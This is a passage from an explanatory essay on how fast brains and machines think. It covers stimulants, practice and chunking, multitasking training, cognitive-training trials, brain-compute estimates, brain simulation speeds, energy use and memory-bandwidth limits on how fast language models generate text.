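People on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine worked longer and moved more items in and out of the knapsack. Their time per move did not clearly change, so they were not obviously thinking faster. With all three drugs, each move added less value on average, a drop equivalent to making the problem 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants' first full knapsack also shared fewer items with the best solution, which Bowman and colleagues took as a sign that people searched less systematically.

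People differed widely around these averages. Those who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and those below average on the placebo tended to rise above it. The correlation was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine.

This was a small trial of single doses in people who did not normally take the drugs, and the researchers did not state in advance what they expected to find on the task. The task also put no real time pressure on people, who used the full four minutes in only about 1% of attempts. Stimulants might help more with dull work, where persistence matters more than planning. But on these problems they made people work harder without improving their results, much as nicotine made people respond faster without clearly raising their intelligence scores.

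### The size of the changes

In healthy adults, these factors change response times by a few per cent to a few tens of per cent. None of them makes a person think several times as fast. The figures for temperature, sleep loss and caffeine are rough estimates, and all the percentages depend on the task.

| Factor | Part of the process affected | Typical size of change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
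| Age, 20 to 60 | Caution, perception and movement | Responses about 25% longer | Strong for slower responses, moderate for the cause |
| Age, 60 to 80 | Drift rate, caution, perception and movement | Responses about a third longer, drift rate about 25% lower | Moderate, with fewer people at the oldest ages |
| Multiple sclerosis | Conduction, but also lost axons and neurons | Visual response about 25–45 ms later, key presses 13–21% later | Strong for the slowing, weak for myelin as the only cause |
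| Cooling by 1 °C | Conduction, synapses and receiving cells | About 5% more time per neural step | Strong for single nerves, weak for thinking |
| Sleep loss | Steadiness of attention | Average responses up to tens of per cent longer in monotonous tasks | Strong for long pauses, weaker for reasoning |
| Caffeine | Alertness | Responses a few per cent shorter when rested, more when tired | Moderate, because withdrawal complicates trials |
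| Stimulants in healthy people | Motivation and choice of strategy | More time and moves, no clear change in time per move | Moderate to weak for hard problems, with one trial of 40 people |

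## What training speeds up

Practice can speed up a particular task far more than caffeine or a good night's sleep can. A beginner at a keyboard may need a second or more to find each letter, while an advanced typist strikes ten keys in that time. The typist's brain doesn't necessarily work faster.

Suppose a task consists of ten steps of 200 milliseconds each, or two seconds in all. Training could shorten each step to 100 milliseconds, cut the number of steps to five, or let the person start the next task when the current one is half done. Each change doubles throughput, from 30 tasks a minute to 60. The first two also halve the latency of each task, while overlapping the tasks leaves it at two seconds. Only shorter steps could mean that the brain has become faster, and they may have another cause, such as knowing which details to look at.

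### Fewer steps through chunking

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested three players, from a master to a novice. In one task, the players copied a position that stayed in view. In another, they saw a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon used the players' glances at the board and long pauses to infer which pieces each player grouped into a chunk, a familiar pattern that memory handles as one item.

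In the memory task, good amateurs can put back about half the pieces from a real game position and novices about a third, while masters do nearly as well as grandmasters. When the pieces are placed at random, players of all levels recall only three or four on average, so masters do not simply have better memories. Masters still have a slight advantage on random boards, which the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* attributes to small familiar patterns that arise by chance.

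By one common estimate, a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Picking one takes at most log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. A person who knew nothing about chess would have to remember each piece separately. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, that takes up to 9.6 bits per piece, or 38 bits for a group of four. Like the typist copying English, the master has less to take in because much of the material is predictable.

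Chunks also help players choose moves. In blitz chess, a player has about five minutes for the whole game and little time to work through possible moves and replies. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' blitz results with their ordinary ratings. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9, although players had less than 5% of the usual time. Strong players evidently owe much of their advantage to fast processes such as recognising patterns.

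However, the correlation only means that the same people tend to win. They may all play worse than usual without changing the results, since their opponents are short of time too. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined games in which the grandmaster Garry Kasparov played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. It described his rating in these games as only slightly lower than in tournaments, but the drop was about 100 points, which would have taken him from first to around tenth in the world. By the standard rating formula, a player who loses 100 points can expect to score 36% against a former equal instead of 50%.

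*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) also found that ratings predict results less well as games get faster. If strong players relied mainly on recognition, time pressure should hurt them less than it hurts weaker players, and ratings should predict results better. Recognising patterns saves experts many steps, but they still gain from calculating ahead.

Memory athletes create their chunks deliberately. In a common system for memorizing playing cards, the contestant first learns a person, an action and an object for each card, which makes 156 associations. Any three cards then form one image, in which the first card's person performs the second card's action on the third card's object. A deck of 52 cards becomes 18 images. At the record pace of 12.74 seconds per deck, a contestant using this system would have about 0.7 seconds for each image.

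Such training can greatly improve memory for one kind of material without improving it for another. Around 1980, Chase and the psychologist Anders Ericsson trained a student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, so that 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers read him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

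### How practice pays off over time

People improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Researchers have described this with two kinds of curve. In a power law, the response time after N trials is

T = A + B × N^(−α)

where A is the shortest time the person can reach, B is the extra time on the first trial, and α sets how quickly that extra time shrinks. In an exponential curve, the extra time halves after every h trials:

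T = A + B × 2^(−(N − 1)/h)

Suppose a person starts at 2 seconds and can eventually reach 0.5 seconds. If α is 0.5 and h is 30, both curves give 0.65 seconds on the hundredth trial, but they differ on earlier and later trials.

| Trial | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 s | 2.00 s |
| 10 | 0.97 s | 1.72 s |
| 100 | 0.65 s | 0.65 s |
| 1,000 | 0.55 s | 0.50 s |
| 10,000 | 0.52 s | 0.50 s |

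Under the power law, the first 99 repetitions make a person about three times as fast. The next 900 increase their speed by about 20%, and 9,000 more increase it by only 6%. Under the exponential curve, further practice has almost no effect after a few hundred trials.

In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reanalysed thousands of individual practice records and found that exponential curves usually fitted better than the power law, which psychologists had treated as the standard description for years. The power law had looked right partly because researchers averaged people who learn at different speeds. If one person's extra time halves every 10 trials and another's every 100, then after 50 trials the quick learner has lost 97% of the extra time and the slow learner only 29%. Their average therefore falls steeply at first and then slowly, much like a power law, although neither person follows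 one.

Both curves apply when a person keeps improving the same method. A new method can lower the limit. Someone who has typed with two fingers for years may gain little from another month of practice but a great deal from learning to use all ten, though they will probably be slower for a while.

### Two tasks at once

Practice can also reduce the delay when two choices compete for the central bottleneck. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) had people press a key according to where a circle appeared while naming the pitch of a tone. The best-known of their three experiments had only about eight participants. After five sessions, they did the tasks almost as fast together as separately. The abstract reports this near-perfect performance for "at least some participants", a qualification missing from the title.

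In *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing*, Tombu and Jolicœur (2004) argued that features of the earlier experiments could have hidden some interference. They ran two experiments designed to avoid this problem and found a statistically significant delay.

Even a delay of zero would not prove that people can make two choices at once. In the earlier timeline, perception took 100 milliseconds, choice 550 and movement 80. Suppose the two stimuli appear together, and practice shortens each choice to 50 milliseconds but changes nothing else. The table gives the response time for the task whose choice must come second.

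| Situation | Task alone | Both tasks together | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 730 ms | 1,280 ms | 550 ms |
| After practice | 230 ms | 280 ms | 50 ms |
| After practice, with this stimulus taking 50 ms longer to perceive | 280 ms | 280 ms | 0 ms |

In the last row, one choice ends just as the other is ready to start, so neither has to wait, even though the bottleneck still handles one choice at a time. ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, behaves similarly. Practice cuts its bottleneck to 50 milliseconds at most, and because the two tasks rarely need it at exactly the same moment, the expected delay is often below 10 milliseconds.

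Brain scans support the idea that training shortens this stage. In *Training improves multitasking performance by increasing the speed of information processing* (2009), Dux, Tombu and colleagues trained seven people for two weeks and scanned them three times. The prefrontal cortex still seemed to handle the tasks one at a time, but finished each sooner. Dux told Medical Xpress that the "thinking" regions become very fast at each task, which frees them for the other.

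Scientific American put the increase in prefrontal speed at about tenfold, which would make the whole response about three times as fast. In the timeline, cutting the choice from 550 milliseconds to 55 shortens the response from 730 to 235. The sample of seven people is also small, and scans of blood flow measure the duration of neural activity only indirectly.

Carrier Management (2026) describes a more recent study with a similar conclusion, in which the psychologist Torsten Schubert and his colleagues in Germany had people practise two tasks for up to 12 days. The participants became faster and stopped making errors, but the underlying processes still did not run completely in parallel, and very small changes to the tasks disrupted performance. On current evidence, practice mostly shortens the stage that causes the queue and does not remove it.

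The gain is also very specific. *Anodal tDCS applied during multitasking training leads to transferable performance gains* cites a study in which practice at choosing responses did not help people with an otherwise identical task that paired the stimuli and responses differently. More complex training tasks do not seem to make the gain more general. In *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements*, people judged shapes while tracking a moving target. Training reduced the loss of accuracy from doing both at once from 15.6% to 12.8%, but it did not help with other tasks that required choosing an action.

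This fits the theory that tasks interfere because they share representations. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* notes that earlier work linked improved multitasking to less overlap between the tasks' representations in the brain. Less overlap would also explain why the gains do not carry over to other tasks. In the paper's experiment, 178 people trained, some while receiving a weak electric current to the prefrontal cortex. Those who received one strength of current also improved on an untrained visual search task, and changes in overlap predicted the gain. The result needs repeating, since the researchers could compare many brain areas and several kinds of stimulation.

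### Does practice speed up nerve signals?

Practice could also shorten each step by adding myelin, and it does seem to change white matter. In 2009, Jan Scholz and colleagues at Oxford had 24 people spend six weeks learning to juggle. Scans then showed that water moved in a more orderly way through the white matter beneath part of the parietal lobe, while 24 people who had not trained showed no such change. But factors other than myelin also affect this measure, and the size of the change did not depend on how well people had learned to juggle.

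Experiments on mice can test whether new myelin helps cause learning. In 2014, Ian McKenzie and colleagues switched off a gene that adult mice need to make new oligodendrocytes, the cells that produce myelin in the brain. These mice had trouble learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Mice that had mastered the wheel before the gene was switched off still ran normally, so the new cells seem to matter for learning the skill but not for performing it. In later work by the same group, the mice that couldn't make new cells fell behind within the first few hours of practice. That is perhaps too soon for much new myelin to form, so the cells may contribute in some other way at first.

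Neither experiment measured conduction velocity, and nobody has shown both that training raises it in people and that this rise explains better thinking. In the earlier example of a 640-millisecond decision, a 10% rise in conduction velocity would save less than 5 milliseconds, while practice can take hundreds of milliseconds off an unfamiliar task. New myelin might help more by making signals from different places arrive at the same time, but nobody has shown this for human thinking either.

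### The ACTIVE trial

Some training programs aim to make people faster in general. ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) is an unusually large and long test of this idea. In 1998 and 1999, researchers in six American cities randomly assigned 2,832 people, with an average age of about 74, to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to no training. Each training group had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks. Some people also had booster sessions 11 and 35 months after the initial training.

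LaMotte (2026) describes the current version of the speed game in *Speed training your brain may lessen risk of Alzheimer's and other dementias*. The player sees one of two vehicles while a road sign appears briefly near the edge of the screen among other signs, and then has to pick the right vehicle and the place where the sign was. The images disappear sooner as the player improves.

Right after training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved on a test similar to the training task, compared with 31% of the untrained group. *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial* (Rebok, Ball and colleagues, 2014) still found an effect size of 0.66 after ten years, between medium and large by the usual convention. But the test measured the shortest display at which a person could identify and locate objects, which is almost exactly what the speed group had practised.

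The benefits hardly spread to other tasks. In the first two years, speed training did not improve memory or reasoning, nor did it help people look up a telephone number or find food on a crowded shelf faster. After ten years, all three trained groups reported less difficulty with daily tasks such as shopping and managing money, but they did no better than the untrained group when researchers tested such tasks directly. The memory group reported the largest benefit, although its advantage on memory tests had disappeared. Some of the trained people probably just felt more confident, especially since the untrained group had no sessions of any kind.

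Driving records are just as hard to interpret. *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* notes that people with speed or reasoning training caused fewer crashes over six years but were involved in more that were not their fault, so their total number of crashes was no lower.

There is some evidence of wider benefits. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Training*, Wolinsky, Vander Weg and colleagues (2013) assigned 681 patients aged 50 or over to speed training or to computerised crossword puzzles, a fairer comparison than no activity. A year later, the speed groups had gained 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations on the Symbol Digit Modalities Test, which they had not practised. In the two-square task described earlier, a gain of 0.35 standard deviations would be about 20 milliseconds, or 5% of the average response time. Training may therefore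 transfer to other quick visual tests, but the effect is far smaller than the gain on the trained task.

### Speed training and dementia

A ten-year follow-up of ACTIVE found a 29% lower risk of dementia in the speed group, according to *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*, though the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) then used health insurance records to follow 2,021 of the participants for two decades.

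| Comparison | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All speed training against no training | 0.87 | 0.72–1.05 |
| Speed training with boosters against no training | 0.75 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Speed training without boosters against no training | 1.01 | 0.81–1.27 |
| Speed training with boosters against speed training without | 0.81 | 0.66–1.00 |

A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that, at any given time, people not yet diagnosed were diagnosed at a rate 25% lower than in the comparison group. News reports focused on this figure, but the difference was not statistically significant for the speed group as a whole, and neither memory nor reasoning training had a significant effect.

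Comparing the booster group with untrained people may also be misleading, because only people who had completed at least eight of the ten initial sessions could receive boosters, and they may have been healthier or more motivated from the start. Among those who dropped out of training early, 52% later had a dementia diagnosis, compared with 43% of those who completed it. The last row of the table avoids this problem because people who had completed the training were randomly assigned to receive boosters or not. The benefit there is smaller, and the confidence interval extends to no effect.

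Coe and colleagues did not mention boosters in their preregistration, the public plan for their analysis. They call this an oversight and point out that boosters had been part of the trial from the beginning. One co-author owns stock in the company that sells the training. Neither fact makes the result false, but a new trial should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

The trial also does not show how a few hours of a visual game could protect someone from dementia decades later. Walter Boot, who studies ageing and took no part in the trial, told LaMotte that people can still be good at the game after 20 years, just as they can still ride a bicycle, but that it is unclear how either skill would lower their risk of dementia. Even if the boosters delay dementia, that would not mean they made healthy people think faster.

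### Action video games

People who regularly play action games, such as shooting games, do better on many tests of attention and perception. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Benoit Bediou and colleagues found that players scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than non-players. This could be because people who are already quick enjoy such games. The effect was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations, in training experiments where researchers assigned people to play.

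Even that estimate is probably too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. With 15 people in each group, the difference has to be about 0.75 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If journals published only significant benefits, published studies would show large gains even if the games did nothing. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues re-examined the training experiments in 2019 and concluded that this bias, and the practice of splitting one group's results across several papers, had inflated the estimate. After correction, the effect was much smaller and possibly close to zero. Another 2018 meta-analysis, by Giovanni Sala and colleagues, also found that video game training had little or no benefit for general cognitive ability.

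Games designed for training may do better. The Scientist's *Video Game Boosts Multitasking Skills* describes NeuroRacer, a driving game that improved people's multitasking for up to six months. A Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference abstract applied the drift-diffusion model to a separate attention test, which people took before and after four weeks of multitasking training. Their drift rate rose, while their caution and non-decision time did not change. This would be expected if training made the decision itself faster, but drift rate also rises when people pay closer attention. A conference abstract is also weak evidence until others repeat the experiment.

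### Speed reading

Speed reading courses promise to make people read several times faster, usually by teaching them to see more words at a glance or to stop saying the words silently. Keith Rayner and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found that people who read much faster than normal understand less. Much like people who skim, trained speed readers can follow the gist of an easy text, especially if they already know the subject, but they miss details and do poorly on difficult material.

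Most reading time goes into recognising words and working out what the sentences mean. Eye movements take up only about 10% of it, so removing them entirely would make reading at most 1.11 times as fast. Some apps try to do this by flashing one word at a time in the same place, but they also stop people from looking back at words they have misunderstood, which lowers comprehension.

Skimming can still be a sensible choice. Suppose a careful reader finishes a 3,000-word article in 12.5 minutes, at 240 words per minute, and can answer 80% of questions about it. A skimmer finishes in 4.3 minutes, at 700 words per minute, and can answer 50%. The skimmer learns nearly twice as much per minute. That is useful for deciding which of twenty articles to read, but not for checking a contract, where a skimmer may miss an important clause. According to Rayner and colleagues, the best way to read faster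 without losing comprehension is to read more and build a larger vocabulary, because familiar words take less time to recognise.

The reader with a large vocabulary, the chess master and the runner who memorised digits all gained speed by learning a great deal about one kind of material. Most large gains from training work this way. Training reorganises a particular task so that it needs fewer steps or a quicker choice, and the gains largely disappear when the task changes.

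## Neurons and computer chips compared

Training can reorganise a task, but a person still does it with neurons, which are far slower than the parts of a computer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about 2 billion clock cycles a second, ten million times as many. He also noted that axons carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while optical signals in a computer travel at the speed of light, at least 2.5 million times as fast. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

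Both ratios depend on which neurons and axons one chooses. The first ratio would be 4 million for a neuron firing 500 times a second, the most the refractory period allows, and about 12 billion for one firing at Lennie's average rate for cortical neurons. Light is 60 million times as fast as a signal travelling at 5 metres per second, a typical speed in human white matter.

Bostrom showed how signal speed limits the size of a system in which a signal must travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A brain could take up at most 0.11 cubic metres, even with the fastest axons, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. With typical axons, the brain could be at most 2.5 centimetres across.

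Like Feldman and Ballard, he argued that slow neurons force the brain to work in parallel, which makes it poor at calculations that need many steps in sequence. He did not conclude that computers think ten million times as fast as people.

### What a chip does in one clock cycle

A simple processor core performs one or a few calculations per clock cycle, while billions of neurons work at the same time. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates that spikes arrive at the human brain's synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second in total. A core running at 2 billion cycles per second has a clock ten million times as fast as a neuron firing 200 times per second. But if it handled one spike arrival per cycle, it would need 5,000 to 500,000 seconds to process the arrivals from one second of brain activity.

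Computer chips also work in parallel. Nvidia's H100, an artificial intelligence processor introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Its clock runs at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so it performs more than half a million calculations per cycle.

A chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay, gives figures for the A100, an older Nvidia chip. Reading from the nearest shared store of data takes about 30 clock cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of artificial neural networks, takes at least 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or over 6,000 cycles. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 cycles.

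Total time also depends on how many steps must run in sequence. A large language model may need 200 matrix multiplications one after another, which would take 20 milliseconds at 0.1 milliseconds each. The brain needs about 150 milliseconds to detect an animal in a photograph, enough for some 13 short neural steps. The chip would complete each step more than 100 times as fast but need 15 times as many steps, so it would finish only about 7 times as fast. These are different tasks, and a network built for photographs could need fewer steps. Engineers can also reduce the number of sequential steps by running parts of a network side by side, though a network with fewer layers tends to give worse answers.

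The speed advantage of machines therefore varies by task. A commenter on the essay estimated that machines were at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit numbers, but that the language models of the time were only about 20 times faster at writing text.

Special hardware could recover more of the ratio. Another comment describes hypothetical hardware with a separate multiplier for each of the 175 billion connections in a large language model, about 310,000 times as many as an H100 has. It might compute each layer in about ten clock cycles. One objection is that a brain-sized version with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole area could run at only about 300,000 cycles a second. Dividing the hardware into many chips, with each layer on its own cluster, would avoid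 the need for a single clock, but signals would still take time to pass between clusters. The machine is speculative and would be very expensive for the work it did.

### How much computation a brain needs

Computer scientists often measure computing power in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is a calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

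The range comes mainly from counting spikes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. If each arrival adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage, it takes about one operation to model. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case the effect is more complicated, which raises the upper end to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron to work out when it fires, which gives the same range for the whole brain.

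Another method, scaling up from artificial networks that imitate the retina, gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead estimates that the brain passes signals along its connections 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second. Supercomputers perform roughly 500 to 600 operations for each comparable step, which would put the brain at about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith cites this calculation but did not check it.

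The estimates differ so much because nobody knows which details of a neuron matter for thinking. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a brain, which range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of individual molecules. Simulations of small animals have not settled the question. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

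Carlsmith's figures are also estimates of what would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to span the river, though a better design might need fewer.

Because this range is so wide, a computer's power cannot be converted into a single thinking speed. A machine with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could do the brain's work 10,000 times as fast if that work takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, but no faster than the brain if it takes 10¹⁷. FLOP/s also measure throughput, so a machine with 100 times the computing power of a brain might run one mind at 100 times human speed, or only be able to run 100 minds at ordinary speed.

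### The speed of a simulated brain

A ratio of speeds applies most directly to a detailed simulation of a brain, because the simulation goes through the same sequence of neural events as the original. If it ran 100 times as fast and still behaved like the original, it would do an hour's thinking in 36 seconds. While computation is the only limit,

speed = available FLOP/s / FLOP needed per simulated second

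The processors also have to exchange spikes. Suppose that the simulation advances in steps of length s, that each step needs W operations, that the machine performs C operations a second, and that the processors spend a time L exchanging messages after each step. Then

speed = s / (W/C + L)

Adding processors raises C and shrinks W/C, but the speed cannot exceed s/L. With a time step s of 0.1 milliseconds and a message delay L of 1 microsecond, the limit is 100 times real time.

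The table applies this to the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

| FLOP per simulated second | Speed from computation alone | Speed with 1 µs of messages per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 40,000 times real time | 100 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 400 times | 80 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 times | 3.8 times |
| 10²¹ | 2,500 times slower than real time | 2,500 times slower |

Communication sets the limit if the brain needs little computation, but barely matters if it needs a lot. In the first case, a neuron model that needs less computation would hardly help. One microsecond is an optimistic communication time, because a single hop in a modern supercomputer takes about that long and a message can need several hops to cross the whole machine. Processors could exchange spikes less often if the simulated signals took longer to arrive. With a minimum delay of 1 millisecond, they could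 exchange them once per simulated millisecond, which would raise the limit to 1,000 times real time.

### How fast simulations run

The fastest simulations of a realistic piece of cortex run at about 20 times real time. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on four Graphcore chips that keep memory next to each core. The simulation reached a record 22.7 times real time, a speed at which a simulated day takes about 63 minutes. Researchers hope to reach 100 times real time, because some kinds of learning unfold over hours or days.

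The chips' clock runs at 1.85 billion cycles a second, some nine million times a neuron's top firing rate. But each simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds took about 4.4 microseconds, or 8,000 cycles. On average, each of the chips' 35,000 parallel threads processed fewer than three active synapses per step. The chips spent most of the time gathering spikes and delivering them to the right neurons, and every core had to wait for the busiest one. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four, the simulation slowed to at most 15.6 times real time.

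The table compares this result with earlier ones for the same piece of cortex. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular task.

| Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine built for neural simulation (2019) | 1.0 | 601 nJ |
| Conventional processors (2022) | 1.9 | 480 nJ |
| One graphics card (2023) | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
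| 35 FPGA boards (2023) | 20 | 48 nJ |
| One FPGA (2024) | 1.3 | 21 nJ |
| Four Graphcore chips (2026) | 22.7 | 13 nJ |

A nanojoule (nJ) is a billionth of a joule, and a synaptic event is the delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron. The energy figures are only roughly comparable, because some cover whole circuit boards and others cover only the chips.

More detailed models are much slower. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that simulating ten minutes of activity in a detailed model of the rat's touch cortex takes about six days on 120 processors, roughly 860 times slower than real time.

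The largest simulations reach the size of a human brain but use simple neurons. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The main runs took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper does not report how much brain activity they covered, so their speed relative to a brain is unknown. *CerebroSim* also describes a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with 26 billion synapses and 9 million neurons modeled in more detail, but does not give its speed relative to real time.

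CerebroSim performed 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, only about 1% of what its processors could do in theory. If Fugaku worked at 1% efficiency, a simulation needing 10¹⁵ FLOP per simulated second would run at about 4 times real time instead of 400, even before counting time for messages. Simulating spikes is inefficient partly because the messages are small. They averaged 357 bytes, while network links work best with several thousand. Feng and colleagues bundled messages and sent many of them while the processors were still calculating. This worked well until the processors had too little left to do. In a simulation of half a brain, doubling the number of nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 increased the speed only about 1.5-fold.

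Even a simulation of a human-sized brain that ran faster than real time would not necessarily think. CerebroSim's synapses do not change, so it cannot learn through them. The researchers tested its computing performance and compared patterns of firing, but did not test whether it could do a task. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes human-scale simulations as feasibility tests and finds that meaningful progress towards reproducing whole brains has so far been made only with small organisms.

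### Energy and speed

The brain runs on about 20 watts. If spikes arrive at its synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second, it uses between 0.02 and 2 trillionths of a joule per arrival, even counting all its other energy use. The Graphcore chips used 13 nanojoules per arrival, or roughly 7,000 to 700,000 times as much. At that rate, simulating a human brain in real time would take between 130 kilowatts and 13 megawatts. Running the simulation 100 times as fast would take 100 times the power, up to 1.3 gigawatts, not counting cooling or the extra energy needed to send messages across a much larger machine.

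The comparison favors the brain, because the chips have to imitate neurons step by step. An H100 draws 700 watts for about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the brain's work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the chip. If it is equivalent to 10¹⁷, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient, and if it is equivalent to 10¹³, the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain. Newer chips do more work per joule. Chips could still improve a great deal, because erasing a bit takes so little energy in theory that an ideal computer could perform up to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts.

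For any given chip design, speed costs power. The power that goes into switching transistors is roughly proportional to

V² × f

where V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. A higher clock rate usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed. If doubling the clock rate took 30% more voltage, the chip would draw 1.3² × 2, or about 3.4 times as much power. Two chips at the original clock rate could do the same amount of work for only twice the power, but only if the work could run in parallel. This is largely why chip makers have added more cores in the past two decades instead of greatly increasing clock rates.

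A better design can still improve both speed and energy use. According to *NeuroRing* (2026), an earlier system of 432 FPGAs simulated the same piece of cortex at four times real time and used 783 nanojoules per synaptic event. The four Graphcore chips were over five times as fast and used about a sixtieth of the energy, though this comparison depends on what each measurement includes. Keeping memory close to the cores reduces the time and energy needed to move data.

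The brain stores information in its synapses, where it also uses it. It is much less able than a computer to gain speed by using more power, because the body's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. A data centre can draw more power as long as its owner can pay for the electricity and remove the heat.

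## How fast language models produce text and finish tasks

A data centre can easily answer more people at once by adding chips and power, but speeding up any one answer is harder. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, usually has to produce each word before it can work out the next, so it writes serially, as people do.

### From prompt to answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token is about three-quarters of a word on average.

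When someone sends a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which the chip can process in parallel because the whole prompt is already there. The network then gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) explains that the network can't generate token N until token N − 1 is finished. To avoid repeating work, the software caches intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and the cache grows as the text gets longer.

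Language models can read much faster than they write. Many large models use only some of their parameters, the numbers learned in training, for each token. Suppose a model has 50 billion of these active parameters. Each takes about two calculations per token, so a 1,000-token prompt, or about 750 words, takes about 10¹⁴ calculations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second could in theory read the prompt in a tenth of a second. That is about 7,500 words per second, roughly 1,900 times a typical human reading speed.

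### The memory limit

Writing is slower because the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting limit for a single stream of text:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read per second. If each of the 50 billion parameters takes up one byte, the chip has to read 50 gigabytes per token. With a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, it can generate at most 160 tokens, or about 120 words, per second. That is 45 times as fast as a person speaking at 160 words per minute.

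At this rate, the chip performs only 1.6 × 10¹³ calculations a second, less than 2% of its maximum. A faster clock would not help much. For the chip design in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), calculation limited how fast it produced text at clock rates up to 400 million cycles a second, but memory was the limit from 600 million cycles a second upward.

The same formula works for small devices. A phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second and runs a model with 8 billion parameters at half a byte each can write at most 19 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that this is in line with current flagship phones. Long texts lower the limit because the chip also has to read the cache. If the cache in the first example grew to 10 gigabytes, the limit would fall from 160 tokens per second to 133.

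Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than calculation speed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an estimate that chips' peak calculation speed triples every two years while memory bandwidth grows 1.6-fold. At those rates, ten years would increase calculation speed 243-fold and memory bandwidth about 10-fold.

### Ways to write faster

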